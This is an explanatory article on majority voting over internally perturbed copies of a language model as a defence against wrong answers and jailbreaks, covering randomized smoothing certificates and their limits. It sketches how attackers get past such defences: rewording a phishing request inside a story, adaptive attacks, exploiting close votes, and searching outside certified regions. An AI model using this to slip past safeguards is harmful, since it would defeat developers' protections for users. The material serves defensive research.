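# Majority voting over internally perturbed copies of a model as a reliability or safety mechanism

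## What it means to vote over perturbed copies of a model

Majority voting over perturbed copies is a way to make a trained neural network more dependable without training another one. An operator makes several copies of the network, each with a small disturbance somewhere inside it, gives them all the same input and returns the most common answer. The hope is that the disturbances will remove a given error from most of the copies but leave correct behaviour intact. For language models, the errors of interest are wrong answers and successful jailbreaks, in which a prompt gets the model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

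The idea came from image recognition. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), Liu, Cheng and colleagues added layers of random noise to an image classifier and averaged its predictions over several runs. In 2018, Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used similar noise in their system PixelDP to obtain a mathematical guarantee.

### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A table turns each token into an embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. The intermediate vectors are called hidden activations. The network finally produces one score, called a logit, for each token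 in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's parameters are the numbers that its layers multiply by and add. The multipliers are called weights and the added terms biases, though people often say "weights" for both. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Unlike activations, parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next.

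There is more than one way to pick the next token from the model's probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same model with the same prompt returns the same string every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, controls how strongly sampling favors the likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

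### Where the copies can differ

The most literal way to make a perturbed copy of a model is to change its weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) write a perturbed model as θ′ = θ + σ·ε(s), where θ is the full list of trained weights, ε(s) is a list of random Gaussian numbers of the same length, σ sets the size of the noise and s is the seed of the random number generator. One only has to store s and σ for each copy, because the same seed always regenerates the same noise. They make many such copies, keep those that score best on a small set of training examples, and take a vote among them.

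Another option is to add noise to the embeddings. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) proposes RESTA, a jailbreak defence that adds noise only to the embeddings of the user's text. It leaves the developer's instructions and the conversation template clean because an attacker cannot alter them. One version of the noise only lengthens or shortens each embedding vector, on the theory that the vector's direction carries much of the meaning.

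Further in are the hidden activations. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, add random numbers between 0 and 0.07 to activations in roughly the top third of the layers of Llama-2-7B-chat. They argue that this is close to changing the weights. Take one unit of a layer, with inputs h_j, weights w_j, bias b and activation function f, and add the same random number ε to each of its weights:

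f(Σ_j (w_j + ε)h_j + b) = f(Σ_j w_j h_j + [b + ε Σ_j h_j])

Adding the same noise ε to every weight of a unit shifts its bias by ε times the sum of its inputs. This sum depends on the prompt, so the equivalence between weight noise and activation noise requires it to be roughly constant across prompts. It also requires a single ε for all the unit's weights, but Gan and Isola do not draw their noise that way. The equivalence is therefore approximate, and results for one kind of copy do not automatically carry over to the other. Activation noise has the practical advantage that a processor can run many copies in one batch, while copies with different weights each need a separate pass.

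Dropout is another way to disturb activations. It sets each entry of a vector to zero with some probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p to keep the average the same. Developers have mostly used it during training, and many recent models omit it. When Liu and colleagues applied 1% dropout while a model answered a commonsense quiz, its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With their additive noise instead, accuracy was 70.8%.

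The amount of noise that counts as small depends heavily on the model. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) perturbed a model's activations on one of two sentences in a prompt, then asked simple comprehension questions. Llama 3.1 8B kept at least 95% accuracy up to a noise level of 0.010, and Qwen3-32B up to 0.22. They also asked which sentence had been perturbed, and at suitable noise levels all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more. The noise is therefore a signal that can itself affect a copy's output, beyond making its answers less precise.

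Unlike random noise, a steering vector is designed to shift a model's activations in a specific direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes the average activation over one group of examples, subtracts the average over another group, scales the result to length one, and adds a multiple of it to the activations at a chosen layer while the model writes. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares five ways of building such a vector. Applying K different steering vectors separately to one model gives K perturbed copies. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) creates copies this way, but to tell their texts apart rather than to have them vote.

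The last place to perturb a model is the logits, where a perturbed copy differs little from ordinary sampling. Sampling at temperature τ is mathematically equivalent to adding random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, multiplied by τ, to the logits and then taking the largest. But sampling redraws this noise at every token, whereas a perturbed copy in the full sense keeps the same perturbation for a whole answer.

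Voting over sampled answers from a single unchanged model is common practice, so it matters whether internal noise adds anything. Liu and colleagues measured how widely ten answers to the same maths question varied, once under activation noise with greedy decoding and once under sampling with no noise. The two measures had a correlation of 0.58 across questions, so the methods overlap, but not quite the same questions appear doubtful under each.

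Changing the text of the prompt is different from perturbing the model's internals. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence by Alexander Robey and colleagues, replaces random characters in copies of the prompt, runs the same unchanged model on each copy and takes a majority vote. Each altered prompt is still a sequence of real tokens that a user could have typed, whereas noise on embeddings or activations generally produces vectors that don't correspond to any text.

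### Fresh noise or a fixed panel

Systems that use the same kind of noise can differ in when they draw it. Gan and Isola draw it once and keep the seeds, so the same copies answer every query. Hase and colleagues draw ten new sets of embedding noise for each prompt and keep them fixed for the first 20 tokens of the response, the only part the noisy copies help generate. Liu and colleagues draw once per answer and use the same noise vector for every token and at every perturbed layer, since independent draws at different layers could partly cancel.

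A steering vector can be fixed in advance or vary by query. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for software that serves language models, lets an operator set the vector once in a configuration file or override it for a single request. *FineSteer* (2026) distinguishes a global vector, which is the same for all queries, from one computed from the activations of each query. When the vector is computed from the query, a "copy" is a rule for perturbing the model in a way that changes with the prompt.

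The choice between a fixed panel and fresh noise affects security. A fixed panel with greedy decoding always gives the same result for the same prompt, so an attacker can reuse a successful prompt indefinitely but gains nothing by resending a failed one. With fresh noise, the result for a borderline prompt can vary between attempts. A successful attack may then fail when repeated, but an attacker can also resend a failed prompt until one draw of the noise lets it through.

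### Counting the votes

Votes are easy to count when answers are short. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses to a question about how many bolts of fibre a robe takes. Two end in 3 and one in 4. Only the final numbers count as votes, so 3 wins even though the reasoning in the responses differs. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, matching the answer strings exactly is enough. For short free-form answers, they first group responses with similar meanings, using a separate language model to measure similarity, and then count the groups.

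Open-ended responses to a dangerous request rarely match exactly, and their wording matters less than whether the model complied. A judge, which is a program or second model, therefore usually labels each response, and the labels are counted as votes. In SmoothLLM, the judge marks each response as a successful jailbreak or not, and the system returns a random response from the majority. Two refusals with different wording count as the same vote, as do two compliant answers that contradict each other. The judge's labeling mistakes also affect the count.

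RESTA votes much earlier, on each token. Ten noisy copies each propose a next token, and the program adds the most common proposal to the text of all ten before the next round. After 20 tokens, the unperturbed model finishes the response. Hase and colleagues justify stopping the vote early by observing that a response that opens with "Sure, this is" usually goes on to comply, while one that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. No copy writes a full response, and the voted text may be one that no single copy would have produced. Because the copies choose from a large vocabulary, a token can also win without a majority, for example with four of the ten votes.

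### The failure share

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and says it is for a security course. The model's developers trained it to refuse to write phishing emails. The operator runs five copies of the model with greedy decoding, adding a separately drawn set of noise to each copy's embeddings. Copies 1 and 2 refuse, and copies 3 and 5 write the email. Copy 4 declines but offers tips on spotting phishing, and the judge labels this response a refusal. The vote is three to two for refusal, so the user receives a refusal.

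Another five copies might have produced the opposite majority. Each randomly drawn copy fails with probability p(x), the prompt's failure share. This is the fraction of all possible perturbed copies that fail on the input x, weighting each copy by how likely the noise is to produce it. Here a failure means writing the email; on a maths question it would mean a wrong answer. Two failures in five suggest a p(x) of 0.4, but the standard error is about 0.22, so the true value could easily be on either side of one half. If p(x) is below one half, a large enough panel will almost always refuse. If the user rewords the story and p(x) rises to 0.8, about four copies in five will write the email and outvote the one that refuses.

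The failure share p(x) depends on the prompt and on the kind and amount of noise. With no noise and greedy decoding, all copies are identical, so p(x) is either 0 or 1 and voting changes nothing. With a handful of hand-picked steering vectors, p(x) is the fraction of those vectors under which the model fails, and it may not predict how often the model fails under other vectors.

### Fewer errors, safety on the worst inputs, and proof

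People who recommend voting may have any of several benefits in mind, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the vote makes fewer errors on average over some collection of inputs. For jailbreaks, the standard measure is the attack success rate, the fraction of attack prompts that produce a harmful answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, compares this rate with and without the defence. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) warns that the rate can shift with the judge model, the temperature and the random seed. For one randomly drawn copy, the expected attack success rate is the average of the failure share p(x) over the attack prompts. For a large panel, the rate is close to the fraction of prompts on which p(x) exceeds one half, which can be lower or higher than that average.

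A vote can do well on average and still fail completely on particular inputs. If p(x) is close to 1 on one prompt in ten thousand, the vote will fail on such a prompt nearly every time, but a test set of a few hundred prompts will probably not contain one. These tail failures are rare in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for them deliberately. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defence that rewrites prompts, uses a fixed set of attack prompts, so its experiments only test the defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. It treats an attacker who knows the exact rewriting rule and can optimise against it as the worst case, and does not claim robustness there. A low success rate for old attack prompts does not show how well a vote would withstand an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

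A certificate is a proof that the output will stay the same, or stay safe, under every change within a stated set, such as every shift of the embeddings up to a certain distance. Unlike an experiment, it covers changes that nobody has tried. But proving that an answer is stable doesn't prove that it is right, and a vote can be provably stable in complying with a harmful request. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, makes a similar distinction for committees of different models. The Condorcet jury theorem implies that a committee becomes more accurate as it grows if its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. Maloyan notes that this gain in accuracy does not by itself establish robustness, which the thesis measures separately as the probability that a decision stays the same under small changes to the input.

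## What a smoothing certificate proves, and about which changes

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's answer with the majority answer it gives under random noise. The certificate is a distance, calculated from the votes, within which no change to the input can alter the majority answer. The mathematics works for any procedure that outputs a label, such as a judge's verdict on whether a language model refused or complied. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to models that handle both pictures and text, using a classifier to sort the generated answers into classes.

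### The certified radius

The standard theorem comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let f be the original model and x an input, written as a list of numbers. The operator adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the list. Under this noise f returns its most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The smoothed model g returns the most common label. The theorem states that g returns the same label at x + δ for every change δ shorter than

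R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If a prompt's failure share is 0.1, p_A is 0.9 and the certified radius is 1.28σ. The full formula also applies when the winner has no majority, so a token with 40% of the votes against 20% for the runner-up has a radius of 0.29σ.

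The operator knows how often f returns the winning label around x, but not at which points, so the proof considers the worst model that could have produced these vote shares. That model returns the winning label on a set of points that holds a share p_A of the noise around x and as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, from a 1933 paper on hypothesis tests, this set consists of the points with the highest ratio of likelihood under the old noise to likelihood under the new. For two Gaussians of equal spread, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

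Moving the centre of the noise a distance ‖δ‖ towards that boundary lowers the winner's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the two-label radius.

The same argument explains why the result is tight. The base model could have a flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For every δ longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base model that has the same vote shares at x but a different majority at x + δ. A real network may well be stable much further out, but proving that would require knowing something about its internals. The theorem is attractive because it requires no such knowledge and holds for a network of any size and design.

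### What a finite vote can certify

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the operator must estimate it from a sample of votes. The usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. It is the value of p_A at which a result at least as favourable as the observed one would have probability α. Setting α to 0.001 gives a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. If all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because the probability of a unanimous vote is p_A^n.

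| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

Nine unanimous votes certify nothing at this confidence, because their lower bound is 0.46, which is below 0.5. Ten, the number of copies in RESTA, certify a radius close to zero. If 900 of 1,000 votes agree, the lower bound is about 0.87 and the radius is about 1.1σ, less than half the 2.46σ that a unanimous vote would give. Increasing the number of unanimous votes from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the radius only from 2.46σ to 3.81σ.

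Cohen and colleagues used 100 votes to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to bound its probability. This took 110 seconds per photograph with a mid-sized image classifier. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* says that certification usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input and calls this impractical for large generative models.

A sharper statistical bound would not help much with yes-or-no votes. For 1,000 unanimous votes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.941, well below the Clopper-Pearson figure. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for how much the votes vary, gives 0.982. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses Bernstein's inequality for votes in which each noisy run contributes a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label.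 It also shows that the variance of such a score is at most σ²L², where L limits how fast the score can change with the input. A model that reacts less sharply to its input therefore needs fewer samples for a precise estimate.

The certificate applies to g, the outcome of an infinitely large vote. An attacker who stays just inside the radius may still push p_A down to slightly above one half. The infinite vote would still return the same label, but a panel of ten would get the label wrong almost as often as right. Cohen and colleagues have their system abstain when a vote is close, and they point out that an attacker can exploit this to force abstentions.

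With a fixed panel such as Gan and Isola's, an attacker can also look for an input on which those particular copies fail. The theorem concerns the whole distribution of noise, so it does not rule out such an input within the radius. Hand-picked steering vectors fit the theorem's assumptions even less well, since they do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

### The certificate covers what received the noise

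In the theorem, δ is a change to the same list of numbers that received the noise. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of smoothing on this basis. Noise on a model's input certifies against altered inputs, noise on the training data against poisoned data, and noise on the parameters against changed parameters. Two voting systems with the same vote shares and the same radius can therefore protect against different kinds of change.

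*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for tokens, because they come from a finite list with nothing in between. SmoothLLM avoids this problem by altering characters, as *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes, so its certificate is measured in characters changed. Another option is to add noise to the embeddings, which are vectors of ordinary numbers. The certificate is then measured in distance between embeddings, and it covers a token substitution if the total distance is short enough. The theorem does not directly cover adding or deleting tokens, because that changes the number of embeddings.

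Suppose an attacker replaces 20 tokens of a prompt, and each replacement moves that token's embedding by a distance d. The total change has length √20 × d, or about 4.5d. The operator holds a vote of 1,000 copies, with noise of standard deviation σ added to the embeddings, and all 1,000 refuse. The certified radius is 2.46σ, so σ must be at least about 1.8d to cover the attack.

If each embedding has 4,096 dimensions, the noise on one token has a typical length of σ√4,096, or 64σ. This is about 116d, or 116 times the length of the attacker's move. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise would still be about 75 times as long as the move.

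The comparison of lengths makes the noise look somewhat worse than it is, because the noise spreads over thousands of directions and only the part along the attacker's move can mask that move. That part has a standard deviation of 1.8d. Someone who knew the original token and its replacement, and had to guess from the noisy embedding which was there, would do best by picking the closer one. They would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

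The noise that masks an attacker's substitutions also masks an honest user's choice of words, so a large certified radius always means that the model's label stays the same under changes of that size, whoever makes them. Twenty tokens is about the length of a short question. A certificate of this size around a short harmful question would force the same label on nearly every question of that length whose tokens lie within d of the original ones, including harmless questions. This matters less on a long prompt, because the attacker controls only part of the text and the rest can still determine the answer.

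### What training on noise can repair

A model trained only on clean inputs usually copes badly with so much noise. In many dimensions, Gaussian noise has almost no probability near its centre, so noisy images look unlike those in an ordinary training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, report that without noise in training, their system PixelDP classified close to zero percent of test images both correctly and with a certificate. The theorem still holds for a model trained only on clean images, but the votes are more divided, so the radius shrinks or disappears. Delattre and colleagues mention the alternative of putting a separate denoising model in front of the original model, which stays unchanged.

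Training helps when the noisy input still contains enough information to determine the answer. A model can learn to use the whole sentence when single words are unclear. But training cannot recover a distinction that the noise has destroyed, so for one token seen in isolation, it cannot exceed the 61% in the example. Training also does not change the scope of the certificate.

In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier became less accurate as the noise increased. It classified 67% of test images correctly with σ at 0.25, 57% at 0.50, and 44% at 1.00. At the lowest noise level, 49% of images were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 0.5, and at the highest, 12% were to a radius of 3. A change of length 1 could alter a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on a 255-step scale of brightness. These classifiers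 were trained on the same noise they faced in testing, so a language model without such training would probably lose more accuracy.

### Noise on hidden activations

Adding noise to a hidden layer gives a certificate against changes to that layer's activations. An attacker who types a prompt cannot set those activations directly, so the operator needs to know how far a change in the prompt can move them. This depends on the sensitivity Δ (the Lipschitz constant) of the layers below the noise, which is the largest possible ratio of a change in their output to the change in input that caused it. If the certified radius at the noisy layer is R, the certificate covers input changes up to R/Δ, so it covers none unless Δ has an upper bound.

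PixelDP shows how to enforce such a limit. Lecuyer and colleagues started from differential privacy, a framework for releasing statistics from a database without exposing anyone's record. A randomized computation is (ε, δ)-differentially private if a small change in the data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε, plus a small number δ (which in this framework is a probability, unlike Cohen's δ). They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. To cover input changes up to length L, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

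σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × ΔL/ε

Doubling the sensitivity of the layers below the noise doubles the noise. The classifier averages its scores over many draws of noise. A prediction is certified if the lowest plausible score of the winning label exceeds e^(2ε) times the highest plausible score of any other label, plus (1 + e^ε)δ. The guarantee also covers anything the network computes from the noisy activations, so the layers above the noise need no special treatment.

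If the weights of the layers below the noise are unconstrained, training makes them larger, which amplifies the signal until the noise is negligible. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the rows or columns of the weight matrices, or by projecting the weights after every training step onto a set for which Δ is 1. They also forbid any connection that bypasses the noise.

They advise putting the noise early in the network, because the simple way to bound the sensitivity of a stack of layers is to multiply the bounds for the individual layers, and the product becomes looser with every layer. For ImageNet, they placed the noise inside a small separate network in front of a large pretrained classifier. They report certified accuracy of 60% against changes up to length 0.1, with ordinary accuracy reduced by 8.5 percentage points.

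Transformers, the networks behind current language models, make this harder. Their central component, self-attention, lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard form has no finite sensitivity if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is no great limitation in practice, because a finite set of possible inputs is bounded. Such a set is bounded, but the resulting sensitivity can still be far too large to use. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) finds that the sensitivity grows with the number of tokens n, as √n in the worst case and at least as n^(1/4) on real data. Making a prompt 100 times as long would raise the sensitivity by a factor of 10 in the worst case, and by at least about 3 on real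 text.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to limit sensitivity from the start of training by constraining the weights of transformers with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text. With a sensitivity bound below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy at predicting the text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. The true sensitivity of that model is surely far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens its largest activation was only 160, while the unconstrained model's was 148,480. But a certificate can use only a proven bound, and dividing any radius by 10^264 makes it too small to be useful. An operator who adds noise after the first few layers needs a bound only for those layers, which should be far easier to obtain, though still harder than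 with noise on the embeddings, where Δ is 1.

Information can also bypass the noise in a language model in several ways. A transformer adds the input of each block of computation to the block's output. If the operator puts noise on the output alone, the clean input bypasses it, so the noise has to go on the sum. Generating text creates another route, because every new token passes through the lower layers, where attention reads the clean activations of the prompt. The proof therefore also has to account for shifts in the activations of every new token. A third problem arises when all tokens share one noise vector, as in the hallucination-detection method of Liu and colleagues, which was not designed to provide a certificate. A higher layer could then in principle subtract one token's activations from another's and cancel the noise.

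### Noise on the weights

When the copies differ in their weights, the certificate covers changes to the weights, and the most common such change is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. Chen and colleagues worked this case out for language models. They write S(θ) for the score, between 0 and 1, that a model with weights θ gets on some benchmark. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁, the average score of the noisy copies around θ₁ is at least

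Φ(Φ⁻¹(average score around θ₀) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖/σ)

This expression is the same as the one in Cohen's proof, except that a benchmark score replaces the vote share and a distance between two sets of weights replaces the change to the input.

Chen and colleagues give the example of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. With σ at 0.003, the noisy copies had an average safety score of at least 0.9. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance of 0.003, the formula guarantees an average score of at least 0.61 afterwards. The guarantee, which they call loose, drops to one half at a distance of 0.0038. Spread over 7 billion weights, that distance is a typical change of about 0.00000005 per weight. The random noise has a length of about 250, which is about 65,000 times the total distance of 0.0038.

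Their measurements explain how a model can tolerate so much random noise and still have such a small certified radius. Along random directions in the space of weights, performance stays almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapses. They call the flat region a basin and find that it widens as models grow. Along the worst direction, found by optimisation, every capability they measured collapses at the smallest step they tried. A random direction is very unlikely to resemble the worst one, so random copies can all look safe even when a short step in the worst direction would ruin the model. The certified radius is small because the certificate has to allow for that step.

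Chen and colleagues expect ordinary fine-tuning to do less harm than random noise because it is meant to improve the model. In support, they trained a small GPT-2 model with noise on its weights and found that it had a wider basin and lost less of its earlier ability in later fine-tuning. The result is useful to developers, but it comes from experiments on particular datasets and is separate from the proof.

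The certificate does not protect against someone who changes only the prompt. For a given prompt, the theorem limits how quickly the failure share can change as the weights change, but it does not relate the failure shares of different prompts. Every copy in a wide basin may refuse a plain request for a phishing email but comply with a cleverly reworded one, and both results would be stable under changes to the weights.

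Changes to weights and changes to prompts are partly linked through the embedding table, which is itself a set of weights. Replacing one token with another has the same effect on the first layer as changing a row of the table. Chen and colleagues use this to derive a bound for token substitutions, with distance measured as the total movement of the embeddings. They call the result a guarantee in their abstract, but a heuristic analysis where they derive it. It applies to tokens whose embeddings almost coincide, such as "hi" with and without a space in front, and they exclude attacks that change how the text divides into tokens. The construction also introduces a complication, because changing a row affects every occurrence of a token, whereas an attacker can replace just one.

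### Averaging separately trained models

A steadier base model can give a larger certified radius from the same noise. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) trained several image classifiers with the same design but different random seeds. For each noisy version of an image, they averaged the classifiers' scores and counted the label with the highest average as one vote. Ensembles of 3 to 10 classifiers had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their best single member. In one set of results, on the small images of CIFAR-10, ten classifiers raised the average radius from 0.535 to 0.648.

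The gain comes from the margin, meaning the gap between the score of the winning label and that of a rival. Under noise this gap fluctuates, and a vote goes wrong when it falls below zero. Averaging k models shrinks the variance of the gap to a fraction

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

of its value for one model, where ζ is the correlation between the models. With ζ at 0.5, ten models leave 55% of the variance, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. If the average gap favours the right label, smaller fluctuations mean fewer wrong votes and a higher p_A.

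Taking more votes from a single model only makes the estimate of its existing p_A more precise, so it does not have this effect. Horváth and colleagues compared both options for one image, using a statistical model fitted to real classifiers. Going from one classifier to 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many noise samples for one classifier raised it by 28%. They also reduced the number of samples needed for certification by a factor of up to 55 by testing a target radius in stages and stopping as soon as the answer was clear.

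The members of these ensembles came from separate training runs. Copies made by perturbing one trained model start from the same learned behaviour, so they would probably be more correlated and bring a smaller gain, but these experiments did not include such copies. The formula also implies that when the average gap favours the wrong label, smaller fluctuations increase both the wrong majority and its certified radius.

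### The effect of dimension

Some limits on smoothing depend on how one measures distance. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied attackers who may change every coordinate of the input a little, for which the natural measure is the largest change to any single coordinate. They proved that under this measure, the certified radius shrinks as 1/√d for an input with d coordinates, for a wide class of noise distributions that includes the Gaussian. This happens because small changes add up when they all point the same way. Shifting every coordinate by s moves their sum by s × d, while independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate moves the sum by only about σ√d.

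For a prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, d is 81,920, and a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies would certify changes of only about 0.009σ per coordinate. This small limit matters most for an attacker who can edit embeddings freely. Someone who types text makes large changes at a few tokens, and Euclidean length measures those changes better. Kumar and colleagues note that the Euclidean radius does not depend on dimension in this way.

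*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that high dimension is a problem for Euclidean distance as well. It cites a proof by Wu and colleagues that the certified radius is always less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing slightly more than a share p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball's radius is roughly σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and the bound is about 5σ in any number of dimensions. The certified radius shrinks only if the model can tolerate no more than a fixed total length of noise, because σ then has to fall as the dimension rises.

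The disagreement thus depends on how much noise a model can tolerate as its input grows. Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can grow with the resolution of an image, and show a photograph that is still recognisable at 224 by 224 pixels under noise that obscures it at 56 by 56. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review of the dispute, considers this argument alongside the results for other distance measures and finds little work on a remedy. The argument works for images because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. It transfers poorly to language because the extra dimensions of a longer prompt mostly contain new words instead of finer detail about the old ones.

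### Stable answers that are wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates of this kind do not yet make models secure. The certified radius is the distance within which the label cannot change, but the label may already be wrong. People often describe the radius instead as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered to cause an error. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that returns the same label for every input with an expected share of 0.75. All its predictions would be certified, but most would be worthless.

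In the phishing example, once 80% of all copies write the email, the vote to comply has a certified radius of 0.84σ. Cullen and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that an attacker who can see the certificates can rule out regions where no attack can succeed and search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Research papers normally avoid the problem of wrong labels by reporting certified accuracy, which counts a prediction only if it is both certified and correct. Measuring this requires the right answers, which researchers have for a test set but a deployed system lacks. The system receives the attacker's reworded prompt without the plain request behind it, so it cannot determine whether it is certifying a sound refusal or a successful attack.

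Their other main objection is that a certificate covers only some kinds of change. A certificate for Euclidean distance does not cover a slightly rotated image, because even a small rotation changes many pixels by large amounts. An attacker who uses a different measure of distance from the defender's may find a change that is small by that measure but that the certificate does not cover. For language models, the obvious counterpart is paraphrase. A jailbreak that puts a request inside a new story replaces most of the tokens and usually changes their number, but keeps the meaning of the request.

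Cullen and colleagues address two objections to their position. The first is that even a partial guarantee improves security. They agree, but expect talk of guarantees to lead operators to neglect other protection, a result they call "security theater". The second is that certificates are currently a research tool for specialists, who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues respond that the specialists' customers and managers may not understand those limits.

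The first reply is persuasive in one situation. An operator can take a list of plain harmful requests, confirm that the vote refuses each one, and compute a certificate around each. This proves that no change within the radius will turn those refusals into compliance, however ingenious the attacker, which no amount of testing could establish. How useful the proof is in practice depends on whether real attacks stay within the radius. In the earlier example, covering 20 substituted tokens took noise so strong that a single word was barely distinguishable from its replacement, and a rewritten story would typically change far more than 20 tokens.

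## How a majority vote changes the rate and the spread of failures

A certificate limits where the majority's answer can change, but whether that answer is right depends on the prompt's failure share p(x). If p(x) is known, the probability that the vote fails is easy to calculate.

### From one copy to a panel

Suppose the operator draws separate noise for each of k copies, with k odd so that a yes-or-no vote cannot tie. On a given prompt, every copy fails with the same probability p, and one copy's failure gives no information about the next copy's noise. The probability that a particular group of j copies fails while the other k − j succeed is p^j (1 − p)^(k−j). There are C(k, j) = k!/(j!(k − j)!) groups of that size. The vote fails when more than half of the copies fail, which has probability

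V_k(p) = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j), summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to j = k

For three copies the sum is 3p² − 2p³, and for five it is 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵. In the phishing example, where p was 0.4, a five-copy panel writes the email 32% of the time. After the user rewords the story and raises p to 0.8, the panel writes it 94% of the time.

| Failure share of the prompt | Five-copy vote fails | 51-copy vote fails |
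|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 5.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 94% | over 99.999% |

Adding copies moves the vote's failure rate on a prompt towards zero if the prompt's failure share is below one half, and towards 100% if it is above. The change is slow when the share is close to one half. At a failure share of 0.49, a 51-copy vote still fails 44% of the time, and the operator would need about 13,500 copies to bring that down to 1%.

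When there are many possible answers, a vote can be right even if more than half of the copies are wrong. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a very large vote is right whenever the correct answer is more common than the most popular wrong one. If 30% of copies give the correct answer, 20% agree on one mistake and the other 50% are spread thinly across other wrong answers, the failure share is 0.7, but a large enough vote is right. A choice between refusing and complying has only two options, so for jailbreaks the dividing line stays at a failure share of one half.

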